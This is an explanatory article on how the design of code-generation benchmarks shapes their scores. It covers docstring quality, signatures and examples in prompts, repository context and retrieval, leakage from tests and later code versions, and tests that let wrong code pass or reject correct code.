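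One MBPP problem is to find the volume of a triangular prism. In the incomplete version, which left out the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the base area as input. In the ambiguous version, which described a three-sided form stretched across a distance, it calculated only the area of a triangle. The contradictory version mixed a request for code with one for a written formula, and the model returned both.

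The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval for three of the seven models.

| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 4.3% |

Across all seven models, incomplete descriptions lowered scores by 13 to 29 points and contradictory ones by 34 to 78. Some of this loss may come from contamination. Larbi and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised a well-known problem can do much worse after even a harmless change of wording.

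Both results can be true because the two studies removed different things. Larbi and colleagues deliberately removed details that the solution needed, while Rahman and colleagues removed whatever the developers had happened to write, much of which a model could work out from the rest of the skeleton. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, a class named `SubdomainMiddleware` has a method named `process_request`, whose docstring says that it adds a subdomain attribute to the request. A model could make a fair guess at that from the two names.

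The classes in RealClassEval also had problems that no docstring would fix. Even with full documentation, the models passed only 25% to 34% of the tests on average. Many failures involved attributes that didn't exist or values of the wrong type, which are typical mistakes for a model that can't see the rest of the project. In HumanEval, by contrast, the description and signature are nearly all a model needs, so a flaw in the description leads directly to a wrong answer.

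The tests probably contributed too. Rahman and colleagues generated theirs automatically, and on average they covered only 59% of the branches in the real classes, so a docstring could improve behaviour that no test checked. For the contradictory descriptions, only code that matches the original meaning passes the original tests, so a model that followed the conflicting half of a description failed even though it had followed an instruction.

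The effect of a docstring in a repository benchmark should therefore depend on the function, with wording probably mattering most for standalone functions like HumanEval's. For a function that depends on several other files, a better description may change little until the model is given those files. The size of the loss from contradictory descriptions also suggests that an outdated docstring does more harm than a missing one, so a builder with limited time should correct false statements before adding missing information.

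## Adding the signature, imports and examples to the prompt

Even an accurate description of a function often leaves out how other code calls it. Tests pass particular arguments in a particular order, so generated code that takes different arguments can fail even if its logic is correct. Benchmark builders can reduce this problem by adding the signature, a list of imports or a few examples to the prompt. Khojah and colleagues measured how much each addition helps on CoderEval's Python tasks, using a set of prompts called CodePromptEval.

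### The CodePromptEval experiment

The team started with its 221-task subset of CoderEval. They read every docstring and deleted anything that did not describe the purpose of the code. An example left in a docstring, for instance, would have ended up in prompts that were supposed to have no examples. They then defined five elements that a prompt could include or leave out:

- The signature comes from the original function.
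- Two examples each pair an input with the correct output. The researchers wrote these by hand, aiming for one typical case and one edge case.
- The package list names the libraries and project files that the function's source file imports.
- A chain-of-thought instruction asks the model to reason step by step.
- A persona asks the model to act as a developer who writes simple, maintainable code.

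Five on-or-off choices give 2^5 = 32 combinations, one of which is the description alone. With 221 tasks, that makes 7,072 prompts. The team ran each prompt three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small 22B. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a low 0.2.

Testing all 32 combinations makes it easier to separate the effects. The signature appears in 16 of them, and each of the other elements appears in 8 of those 16 and in 8 of the 16 without a signature. If the prompts with signatures do better, it can't be because more of them also had examples.

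### Building the prompt for `hydrate_time`

One of the tasks is a function called `hydrate_time`. Its description is "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format." Every prompt also tells the model to respond with one Python function. Given only this, a model could reasonably write:

```python
def nanoseconds_to_time(ns):
    s = ns // 1_000_000_000
    return f"{s // 3600:02}:{s // 60 % 60:02}:{s % 60:02}"
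```

This correctly converts 4,523,000,000,000 nanoseconds to 01:15:23. But the description doesn't mention time zones or define "fixed format", so the model had to guess the format.

The signature, `def hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)`, shows that the function has a second, optional input, which is probably a time zone. The code above would crash if a test passed one. Programmers use "hydrate" for turning raw data into an object, so the function may need to return a time object instead of text. The signature does not show whether `tz` is an object, a number or a name such as Europe/Paris.

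The examples supply the missing information. In the first, the inputs 4523 and 3600 give 01:15:23+01:00, so `tz` must be an offset in seconds. In the second, the inputs 4523605 and None give 01:15:23, so a missing time zone means no offset in the output. The examples also show the number and order of the inputs, which is much of what the signature provides.

The paper prints both examples with the wrong units. A time of 01:15:23 is 4,523 seconds after midnight, but 4,523 nanoseconds is less than five millionths of a second. The first example is correct only if the input is in seconds, and the second only if it is in milliseconds. Khojah and colleagues wrote tests to check their examples, so the printed versions may be simplified. A model that followed the printed examples instead of the description would get the conversion wrong. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering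 Techniques Across LLM Versions*, reused the dataset and dropped three tasks because their examples lacked inputs and outputs or contained wrong information. `hydrate_time` may have been one of them.

The package list for this task is `time`, `pytz` and `datetime`. Python's `datetime` module has a type for times of day, and `pytz` handles time zones, so the list makes a time object a more likely guess. It doesn't show which of the three packages the function needs. The other two elements, the chain-of-thought instruction and the persona, contain no facts about `hydrate_time`.

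### Which additions raised the score

GPT-4o did best with the signature and examples together, at a pass@1 of 57.5%, and worst with the chain-of-thought instruction alone, at 47.1%. Khojah and colleagues considered this difference, about 23 of the 221 tasks, surprisingly small. Using the study's published data, Rudyk and colleagues found that the description alone had scored 47.5% and the examples alone 51.7%.

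More information did not always help. Using all five elements gave a lower score than using only the signature and examples, and the package list alone was among the worst prompts. Adding both the examples and the chain-of-thought instruction to the signature raised the score by only 0.1 points.

The researchers used a linear regression to estimate the effect of each element. A regression of this kind treats the pass rate as a starting level, plus an amount for each element in the prompt, plus a correction for each combination of elements. With only the signature (S) and the examples (E), it would be:

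pass rate = a + b·S + c·E + d·S·E

S is 1 when the prompt includes the signature and 0 when it doesn't, and E does the same for the examples. The score for the description alone is a, the signature alone adds b, the examples alone add c, and d is the correction when both are present. For GPT-4o, a is 47.5 and c is 51.7 − 47.5 = 4.2. The score with both is 57.5, so b + d must be 5.8, which is how much the signature adds to a prompt that already has examples.

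If the signature alone scored about 57%, b would be 9.5 and d would be −3.7. A negative d means the two together add less than the sum of their separate effects. One would expect this if they give the model some of the same information, as they do for `hydrate_time`.

The full regression covers all five elements and their combinations, and gives each effect a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the element or combination made no real difference. The signature had a significant positive effect for all three models, and the examples had one for GPT-4o and Llama 3 but not for Mistral. The package list, the chain-of-thought instruction and the persona had no significant effect on correctness for any of the models. They tended to produce code with fewer code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, but CoderEval's tests don't check for these.

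The elements that helped are the ones that specify what the tests require. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026), 88% of participants found it useful to specify the input and output format, but adding more examples was among the changes seen as less useful.

A signature could also help because a distinctive name might lead the model to reproduce code it memorised in training. Khojah and colleagues checked for this by measuring how closely the generated functions matched existing ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, 85% of the functions had a maximum similarity below 0.4 and none exceeded 0.7. Word-for-word copying is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, although the team notes that the method can miss code with the same structure but different wording.

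### How the errors change

Across all 7,072 prompts, an average of 3,381 of GPT-4o's functions failed per run. Of these, only 27 had invalid syntax, 2,051 crashed while running, and 1,303 ran to the end but gave a wrong result. Crashes made up about 61% of the failures, and the shares for the other two models were similar (58% for Llama 3 and 66% for Mistral).

Python labels each crash with an error type, and four types account for most of the failures:

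| Error | What it usually means here |
|---|---|
| TypeError | The function takes the wrong number of arguments or misuses a value's type |
| ImportError | The code imports something that doesn't exist |
| AttributeError | The code uses an attribute that the object doesn't have |
| AssertionError | The function ran, but a test found the wrong result |

Without a signature in the prompt, GPT-4o and Llama 3 produced more TypeErrors and ImportErrors. The TypeErrors mostly came from functions with the wrong number or order of arguments. The `hydrate_time` code above would fail this way, because a test that passes two arguments would raise a TypeError before the function ran. With a signature, a larger share of the failures were AssertionErrors, so the function had the right interface but the wrong behaviour. Mistral's errors showed no clear pattern, except that it produced more AttributeErrors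 when the prompt included a signature.

The share of AssertionErrors among failures can rise even when their number stays the same. Suppose that 100 functions fail, 40 with wrong results (AssertionErrors) and 60 with crashes. If adding the signature makes 15 of the crashing functions pass, the same 40 wrong results rise from 40% to 47% of the remaining failures. The number of AssertionErrors can also rise, because Python stops at the first error. Once the signature removes a crash, the tests may reveal a wrong result that the crash had hidden.

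Khojah and colleagues also read 40 failed functions for tasks that the model had solved with a different prompt. Some failed because the model did not write the function as a method of a class. It left out `self`, the first parameter, through which a Python method receives its object, unless the prompt included the signature. The examples mostly helped with wrong results that occurred because the descriptions had not specified edge cases or the output format. The team thought that a developer could easily fix many of these failures, often faster than writing a better prompt.

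A benchmark meant to measure coding ability should include the function's signature in the prompt. Otherwise, part of the score depends on how well the model guesses an interface that someone else has already chosen, rather than on whether it can implement the behaviour. Developers who ask a chatbot for code don't always provide a signature, which is some reason to test without one. But they can adjust the rest of their program to fit the answer, while a benchmark's tests are fixed.

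### The wording of the package list

Khojah and colleagues first introduced the package list with the words "The function uses the following packages". This caused errors in which the model used the wrong packages. The list came from the import statements at the top of the source file, which serve every function in the file, so the wording was wrong for functions that used only some of them. The team changed it to say that the function "has access to (but does not necessarily use)" the packages, which reduced the problem.

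A builder could instead list only the packages that the reference solution uses. That would make the original wording true but reveal part of the solution. For `hydrate_time`, listing `pytz` as required would practically show the model how to handle the offset.

Even with the better wording, some functions failed with ImportErrors. The team checked five of these failures at random and found that the list had named a package that was local to the project or unfamiliar to the model. The model then tried to import nonexistent functions from that package. A name such as `utils` doesn't show what the file contains, so it can lead a model to guess. This may be why the package list had so little effect overall, since it helps with well-known libraries but can do harm with project code.

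### Correcting function names before testing

If the prompt omits the signature, the model has to make up a name for the function, but the tests call the function by its original name. Khojah and colleagues' harness therefore replaced the generated name with the expected one before running the tests. Otherwise, `nanoseconds_to_time` would have failed even if its code was correct, and nearly every prompt without a signature would have scored close to zero.

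This correction does not cover parameter names. Python lets a caller pass arguments by name, as in `hydrate_time(nanoseconds=0, tz=3600)`. If the model had named the second parameter `offset`, that call would raise a TypeError even if the function's logic were correct. At one point, the paper describes replacing the whole signature, not just the function name. But the many failures from wrong numbers of arguments suggest that the harness replaced only the function name, because a corrected signature would have accepted those calls.

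The measured benefit of the signature depends on this step. The harness supplies the function name in every case, so the comparison excludes the benefit of telling the model what to call the function. On a platform that doesn't change function names, adding the signature would make a far larger difference than it did here.

### What CoderEval's own prompts contained

The papers disagree about whether CoderEval's prompts include a signature. Yu and colleagues write that the models in their experiments received a docstring, the function name and the signature. Khojah and colleagues write that most code generation benchmarks build their prompts from documentation without the signature, and cite CoderEval as their source. Both agree that CoderEval's data includes signatures, and Khojah and colleagues extracted theirs from it.

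Yu and colleagues are probably right, since they ran the original experiments. They do not mention renaming functions before testing, and without that step, models that had not seen the name should have failed almost everything. The other team may have been describing only the docstring, which was the basic prompt.

The released files fit this explanation but do not prove it. In the copy in nov3630's *Data4RLCoder* on Hugging Face, the Python file for the original docstrings is 166 kB, about 720 bytes for each of 230 tasks. A typical CoderEval description of around 40 tokens needs fewer than 200 bytes, so the rest could hold a signature or other information.

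The scores don't settle the matter either. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a pass@1 of 21.1% on the Python tasks in the original CoderEval experiments. When Rudyk and colleagues ran a model of the same name with only the stripped descriptions, it solved about 42% of 195 tasks. Even if it had failed all 35 remaining tasks, its score would have been over 35%. A signature should raise the score, so something else must explain why the model did so much worse with prompts that supposedly had one. The two experiments used different temperatures (0.8 and 0.2) and different procedures for extracting and testing the code, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

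Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) add to the confusion in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*. They say each CoderEval task consists of a description, a reference solution and a set of tests, with no separate signature, but some of their prompts tell the model to follow the signature given in the docstring or leading comments. CoderEval scores from two teams are hard to compare unless both publish a complete prompt.

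HumanEval leaves less room for this kind of disagreement because each prompt presents the signature and docstring as a single block of text. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that 97.6% of HumanEval prompts also contain examples, so nearly all of them have the combination that worked best in CodePromptEval. When a model scores higher on HumanEval than on CoderEval tasks without signatures or examples, part of the difference may come from the prompts rather than the functions.

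In HumanEval's problems 81 and 149, the examples call the function in a way that doesn't match its signature. Examples seem to matter less in HumanEval, though. *PanGu-Coder* (2022), which introduced the model of that name, removed the examples, the type declarations or both from the prompts and found no consistently significant difference. The model was small by current standards, and its training data rarely contained examples in this format. HumanEval's descriptions are also more complete than the single sentence for `hydrate_time`, so an example can add less.

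### Results with other models

In August 2026, Rudyk and colleagues published a partial replication of the CodePromptEval experiment. They tested the description alone, the examples and the chain-of-thought instruction, but not the signature or the package list. They excluded the three tasks with faulty examples and another 23 for which at least one response was unusable, for example because it contained no code or hit the length limit. The table compares their GPT-4o results with the original ones.

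| Prompt | Original, 221 tasks | Original, same 195 tasks | Repeat, 195 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 47.5% | 47.7% | 42.3% |
| With examples | 51.7% | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| With chain-of-thought | 47.1% | 47.2% | 41.0% |

The three prompts ranked in the same order, but every score fell, by 6.5 points on average. The smaller set of tasks can't explain the drop, because the original scores barely change when restricted to the same 195 tasks. The cause may be a different version of GPT-4o, the outside service the team used to access it, or their limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The drop is larger than the gain from adding examples in either study, so a difference of a few points between prompts is meaningful only if the same team tested both under the same conditions.

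The benefit of the examples also shrank, from 3.9 points to 1.3. Among the other models, examples raised the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Mistral Large by 4 to 5 points and Qwen2.5 7B's by less than one point, but lowered Qwen2 7B's by about two points. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved slightly more tasks than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's best score in the repeat was about 46%, from a prompt that combined correct worked explanations with deliberately scrambled ones. The correct explanations showed how each input leads to its output, so they may have given the model more information than the plain examples did.

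None of these models dates from 2025 or 2026. To reduce the risk of contamination, Rudyk and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before CoderEval's publication in February 2024. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out all current models.

The closest test on a newer model is by Cheng and Mastropaolo, who ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, on all 460 CoderEval tasks. They compared a basic instruction with one that also told the model to stick strictly to the signature, parameters and output type. With no examples in the prompt and no randomness in the output, pass@1 rose from 20.9% to 24.4% in Python and from 39.6% to 42.2% in Java, but neither change was statistically significant. In a second test with more randomness, the Python score fell slightly. The experiment measures the effect of telling a model to obey a signature, not of giving it one it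 would otherwise lack.

They also used a different kind of example, giving the model three other tasks with complete solutions. Researchers usually call this "few-shot" prompting, but Khojah and colleagues use the term for inputs and outputs of the target function itself. A solved task from another project shows the model what an answer looks like but gives it no information about the function it has to write. With the same three solved tasks in every prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's Java score under the basic instruction fell from 39.6% to 14.4%. Choosing solved tasks that resembled the target raised it only to 26.1%. In Python, neither the fixed tasks nor the similar ones made much difference.

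No published study appears to have compared CoderEval prompts with and without signatures on a model from 2025 or 2026. The chain-of-thought instruction has probably become even less useful since the original experiment, because many current models reason before answering by default. The signature should still matter, because no model can infer from "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format" that the tests will pass a second argument, unless it has memorized the project or has access to code that calls the function.

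## Deciding how much of the repository the model sees

Neither a signature nor a docstring names the project code that the developer used inside the function. One of DevEval's tasks is `iteratepath`, a function from the Python library PyFilesystem that returns the components of a file path as a list. The original calls `normpath`, a helper function in the same file that first removes duplicate slashes and resolves references to parent folders. A model that sees only the description and signature might write:

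```python
def iteratepath(path):
    return [part for part in path.split("/") if part]
```

For the path `docs/../img`, this returns `docs`, `..` and `img`. The project's version should return only `img`, because `..` cancels the folder before it. The model could write its own code to resolve `..` or call `os.path.normpath` from Python's standard library, but either might treat unusual paths differently from the project's helper. Even an expert programmer couldn't know about the helper without looking at the project.

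### Six choices of context

Benchmark builders have six main options for what repository context to add to the description and signature, including adding none. With each option, the task tests something different.

| Context | What the model also sees | What the task mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Writing self-contained code, and guessing or remembering project names |
| Preceding code | The file up to the target function | Continuing a file, as an editor's autocomplete does |
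| Whole file | The rest of the file, or the names in it | Picking out the relevant parts of nearby code |
| Oracle context | Only the elements that the reference solution uses | Using the right parts once someone has found them |
| Retrieved code | Whatever a search tool selects from the project | The search tool and the model together |
| Calling code | Functions that call the target function | Inferring the required behaviour from how other code uses it |

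*RealCode*, by Zadorozhny, Levichev and colleagues, shows the model only the code that precedes the function in its file. It is part of MERA Code, a suite of coding benchmarks, and has 802 tasks from 95 Python repositories created in 2024. The harness inserts the model's answer directly after the code in the prompt and runs the project's tests. How much this context helps depends on the function's position, since a function near the top of a file may come with little more than the imports. The prompt also leaves out some helper functions, because Python functions can call others defined further down the file.

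CoderEval has data for two of the other choices. For each function, its *all_context* lists every type, variable and callable function that the file defines or imports, and its *oracle_context* lists only those that the reference solution uses. Both lists contain names, not full code, so a model would learn that `normpath` exists but not how it works. Yu and colleagues gave the models neither list, and used the oracle context only to check whether the generated code mentioned the right elements. Listing every helper a function needs is already part of designing it, and they pointed out that a user would rarely know the oracle context in advance.

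Retrieval is closer to what a coding assistant does in a large project. In the version that *MRCoder* (2026) defines, software splits the repository into functions and classes, ranks them by similarity to the prompt and gives the model the top K. But a function may need code that doesn't resemble it. AlignCoder, a retrieval system of this kind, missed the helper `normpath`, which had a similarity score of 0.592, because the five functions it selected all scored at least 0.792. One of those was `parts`, which also splits a path but returns the pieces in a different form, and the model made an error by copying it. Another system, RepoScope, starts from the code that the target function imports. It also missed `normpath`, which is in the same file as the target function and so didn't need to be imported. Showing the model the whole file would have worked better here than either system.

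### Full code, docstrings or signatures only

RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 Python functions, tests how much detail a model needs about each helper. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, took the project elements that each reference solution uses directly, so all their prompts contain a form of oracle context. The full prompts include the helpers' complete code (363 tokens on average), the medium prompts keep their signatures and docstrings (253 tokens), and the small prompts keep only the signatures (180 tokens).

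The table shows pass@1 with plain prompts, which put the context before the target function and add no instructions.

| Model | Full | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 40.93% | 35.92% | 39.80% |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 38.65% | 32.96% | 35.66% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 27.77% | 18.70% | 23.27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.27% | 23.15% | 22.59% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27.8% | 23.2% | 24.9% |

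Full context gave all 13 models their best scores, but signatures alone came within three points on average. Adding docstrings to the signatures made 12 models worse. Hai and colleagues suspect that a series of functions with docstrings but no bodies looked like worked examples, which misled the models about what to write. Their results with explicit instructions support this. Of the four models tested with those instructions on all three versions, three did better with signatures and docstrings than with signatures alone, and two did better with signatures and docstrings than with full context. The advantage of full context therefore depends partly on the prompt format.

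How much a model gains from seeing full context instead of signatures alone also depends on its training. Fine-tuning StarCoder2 on functions shown together with their dependencies raised its score with signatures alone from 23.27% to 27.27%, but its score with full context only from 27.77% to 28.45%.

RepoExec has no version without context, so it can't show how much a model gains from seeing the helpers. With full context, every model saw all the direct dependencies but still failed more than half the tasks. The best score was 42.57%, from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The prompts left out any further code that those dependencies call, which may explain some of the failures. Others probably come from coding mistakes, vague docstrings or the tests, which language models wrote.

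The researchers also measured how many of the helpers a model used. If S is the set of dependencies in the prompt and G is the set of names in the generated code, the dependency invocation rate is:

DIR = |G ∩ S| / |S|

A solution that uses two of three available helpers scores 2/3, whether or not it passes the tests. GPT-4o scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 on this measure (81% against 71%) but had a lower pass@1 (37.14% against 42.57%), so calling the right helpers doesn't guarantee correct code. Some models passed the tests by writing their own version of a helper instead of calling the existing one. Pass@k counts this as a success, but the project then has two copies of the same logic to maintain.

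### CoderEval and DevEval with retrieved context

*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for the same models with and without context. Its system, DyCoder, searches the project in two ways. In the first, a language model uses the folder structure and function names to pick a few starting points. It then reads one function at a time, adds the functions that function calls to the list of candidates, and keeps the five most useful after up to ten steps. The second is an ordinary similarity search that adds the ten functions most similar to the target's signature and docstring. On `iteratepath`, DyCoder found `normpath` and the model wrote a correct solution.

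The table gives pass@1 on CoderEval's Python tasks and on DevEval. "Simple search" selects pieces of code by similarity alone.

| Model | CoderEval, no context | CoderEval, simple search | CoderEval, DyCoder | DevEval, no context | DevEval, simple search | DevEval, DyCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 24.00% | 39.83% | 51.04% | 13.91% | 31.87% | 47.25% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.35% | 36.17% | 49.48% | 12.90% | 27.34% | 46.88% |
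| GPT-4o-mini | 20.78% | 28.26% | 40.35% | 5.18% | 15.37% | 28.39% |

With DyCoder's context, every model's score roughly doubled on CoderEval and more than tripled on DevEval. The reference solutions for 209 of DevEval's 1,825 tasks failed in the test environment. Liu and colleagues counted those tasks as failures for every method, so the highest possible DevEval score was 88.5%.

They also tested each half of DyCoder separately. On CoderEval, Qwen3-Coder gained 18.5 points from following calls, 17.2 from the similarity search and 25.1 from both, so the two must often have helped with the same tasks. On DevEval, it gained 22.8 points from following calls, 10.0 from the similarity search and 34.0 from both, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. DevEval's functions depend on more project code, and more of that code is in other files, so a search for similar functions is probably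 less likely to find it.

### Missing information or missing ability

Without context, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 24.00% on CoderEval, close to the 21.13% that gpt-3.5-turbo, a much older and weaker model, scored in the original paper. Over a similar period, scores rose to 95% or more on HumanEval, where the prompt contains nearly everything a model needs. Scores without context did not improve on DevEval either. GPT-4 solved 17.4% of its tasks from the requirement and signature in 2024, and DeepSeek-v3.2 solved 13.91%, or 15.7% excluding the 209 automatic failures. One explanation is that the models had improved but still lacked the information they needed.

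The comparison between gpt-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-v3.2 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Yu and colleagues sampled ten solutions per task at a temperature of 0.8, while Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and corrected the indentation of the generated code. Other teams' scores without context are also quite different. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* reports 28.87% on the same 230 tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and unlikely to be better at programming than DeepSeek-v3.2. Khojah and colleagues measured 47.5% for GPT-4o on 221 of the tasks, using descriptions without signatures. The old and new models could therefore have scored nearly the same partly because their setups differed.

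The dependency levels also help estimate the effect. In the 221-task subset, 77 functions (35%) need only built-ins, the standard library or public packages, so a model that solved only these would score 35%. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored well below that without context, so missing project code can't explain all its failures. A model can exceed 35% by guessing an attribute's name, writing its own version of a helper or remembering the project from training. GPT-5.2-Codex, the strongest model in the calling-context study, scored 35.59% with only the signature and description, so ability still makes some difference without context.

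The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' experiment, which kept the model, tasks and tests the same. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 27 points from DyCoder's context, equivalent to about 62 of CoderEval's 230 tasks. The model could evidently solve these tasks once given the right code, so missing information caused more than a third of its failures without context. This is probably an underestimate, because the search sometimes misses what a function needs.

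Helper names were only part of the missing information. Similar functions can contain most of the answer even if the target never calls them, and providing only these functions raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 24.35% to 41.57%. This help is realistic, since developers also copy from neighbouring functions, but adapting existing code is easier than writing it from a description.

A CoderEval score obtained without repository context is a poor measure of how well a model would work inside a project. A score obtained with retrieved context is more realistic, but it measures the model and the search tool together. Researchers comparing models should give them all the same retrieved code, because if each model does its own searching, as in DyCoder, a difference in scores could come from the search or from the code generation.

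### Code that calls the function

Developers often write the call before the function. Someone writing a web page might call `fetch_user_config(uid)`, use the result to choose the page's language, and only then write the function. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (May 2026) introduced CallerEval, a benchmark for this situation, with 263 Python functions and real code that calls them. Each function has 4.22 callers on average, and by default the model sees one.

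One task, `split_fd`, has a description that tells the model to "Split a file descriptor into read and write ends". A file descriptor is the number an operating system uses for an open file or connection. The calling code contains this line:

```python
fd, fileobj = self.split_fd(fd)
```

The variable names in the calling code suggest that the function returns a descriptor and the object it belongs to, as the reference solution does. The description is misleading, and a model that followed it tried to return a read end and a write end.

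Adding a caller to a prompt that already had the signature and description raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score from 24.55% to 32.55% on CallerEval and from 35.59% to 42.43% on CoderEval. Smaller and older models did not always benefit, and CodeGen-350M fell from 16.96% to 8.78% on CoderEval, probably because the extra code distracted it. Tasks that include a caller therefore also test whether a model can handle a longer, messier prompt.

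The researchers tried to find out which parts of the calling code matter, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model they had trained on such examples.

| What the model saw of the caller | CallerEval | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole calling function | 22.81% | 23.65% |
| The call and the conditions or loops around it | 21.56% | 19.65% |
| The call and how the caller uses the result | 19.13% | 18.87% |
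| Only the call itself | 17.90% | 17.04% |
| Unrelated code of similar length | 11.86% | 17.74% |

On CallerEval, the code around the call clearly helps, but unrelated code does not. The CoderEval results are less convincing because unrelated code did slightly better than the call on its own. A likely reason is that the researchers found no caller for 66 of the 230 CoderEval functions and made up a minimal call for each, which can't contain much information about the intended behaviour.

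CallerEval's design also favours this kind of context. When a project had no reusable tests for a function, the researchers wrote some based on how other code calls it. In those cases, the calling code in the prompt hints at what the tests check. This suits a benchmark of whether new code fits its surroundings, but the gain from this context might be smaller with tests written independently of the callers.

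### Leaks from the project's tests

Retrieved context can also include the target function itself or the project's tests, neither of which the model should see. The builder has to remove the target function before the search begins. The tests are easier to overlook. A test for `iteratepath` would call it with a particular path and compare the result with the expected list, and a search for code related to `iteratepath` could easily find that test. The model would then have worked examples like those in CodePromptEval, but taken from the tests that decide its score, so it could pass by handling only those inputs.

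Liu and colleagues found that RepoScope's released code leaves the target function's tests in the searchable repository, which they warn may have inflated its performance. For their own comparison, they hid the target function and blocked every method from reading test files. With these restrictions, RepoScope with DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 43.22% on CoderEval and 45.39% on DevEval. They don't report scores for the same setup with the tests visible, so the size of any inflation is unknown. A benchmark could show some tests on purpose, since some developers write tests first, but it would then need different tests for scoring.

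### Leaks from later versions of the project

Most benchmark builders download the current version of a project and delete the target function. The rest of the repository may include years of work done after the developer wrote that function. *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a function called `register_lookup`, added in 2019, and a nearly identical one called `register_instance_lookup`, added in 2022. A model asked to write the first can copy the second, which the original developer could not do. The current version can also lack code that the developer had. In the same project, a developer replaced a class called `Migration` with a function of the same name, so a model given the latest version cannot see the old class that the developer could have worked from.

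To measure the overall effect, the researchers built HumanEvo, a benchmark with 200 Python and 200 Java tasks. Each task comes from a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. They collected 12,039 pull requests and kept accepted ones that added a new function and tests for it. They then ran the tests before and after adding the new code, and required at least one to change from fail to pass. For each remaining task, they restored the project to its state just before the function was added and took context from that version. They compared this with taking context from the latest version, using the same models and retrieval method.

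| Model | Python, latest version | Python, restored version | Java, latest version | Java, restored version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 26.5% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.5% | 25.5% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 31.0% | 25.0% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 29.0% | 22.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

All seven models did worse with the restored version, by 6 to 8 points in Python and 2.5 to 6 in Java. Zheng and colleagues also gave the models whole files instead of retrieved pieces and found larger drops in Java. GPT-4, for example, fell from 22.0% to 13.5% when it saw only the target's own file. In Python, the version of the project mattered more than the type of context. With restored projects, GPT-4 scored 26.5% with retrieved code, 27.0% with the target's file and 28.0% with the imported files as well.

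The paper's inflation figures, 10.0% to 61.1%, are drops expressed as a percentage of the inflated score. The largest drop was from 18.0% to 7.0%, so the latest version had raised that model's score to more than two and a half times its realistic value.

Most of the effect came from future code that helped the models. In Python, GPT-4 solved 15 tasks only when given the latest version of the repository and none only when given the restored version. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in Java, the counts were 20 and 10, so deleted code also matters. Some of these differences would appear between any two runs, because the models' output is partly random. Functions that depend on code outside their own class had the largest average relative drop, 30.9%, compared with 14.0% for those that depend only on their own class.

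The inflation also appears quickly. When the researchers moved the Python projects forward one minor release at a time, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 51 solved tasks to 60 after two releases and 65 after ten, so using a version from shortly after the function was written would not prevent the inflation.

Restoring the project to its earlier state may hide slightly too much. If a pull request added both a function and a helper it uses, the restored version could lack both, although the developer knew about the helper. Part of the drop in performance might come from such cases rather than from removing future code.

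Zheng and colleagues list CoderEval among the benchmarks that ignore this problem, so DyCoder's results on it probably benefited from some later code. In HumanEvo's Python tasks, retrieval scores fell by 19% to 25% in relative terms. The same relative drop would lower DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 51.04% to about 38% to 41%. This estimate is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it is still far above the 24.00% that DeepSeek-v3.2 scored without context.

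## Choosing tests and finding what they miss

Whether a generated function passes depends only on the tests, so a solution can omit a requirement in the docstring and still get full credit if no test checks it. A solution that follows the docstring can also fail if a test checks behavior the docstring doesn't specify.

### One false pass and one false fail

A false pass is a wrong solution that the tests accept. HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show an answer from ChatGPT that works like this:

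```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line is right, but the third turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets don't keep their elements in order. Python happens to list a set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order, so the function correctly returns 2, 3 for the lists 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2. But if both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6. HumanEval had no test that exposed this, so the wrong function passed.

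A false fail is a correct solution that the tests reject. One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported bugs in existing projects. A bug report for the web framework Django said that a date field should not crash when someone submits an extremely large year, month or day. The hidden test requires the field to return the text `0-0-0`, which the report never mentions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a programmer could stop the crash by returning the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but this solution would fail the test.

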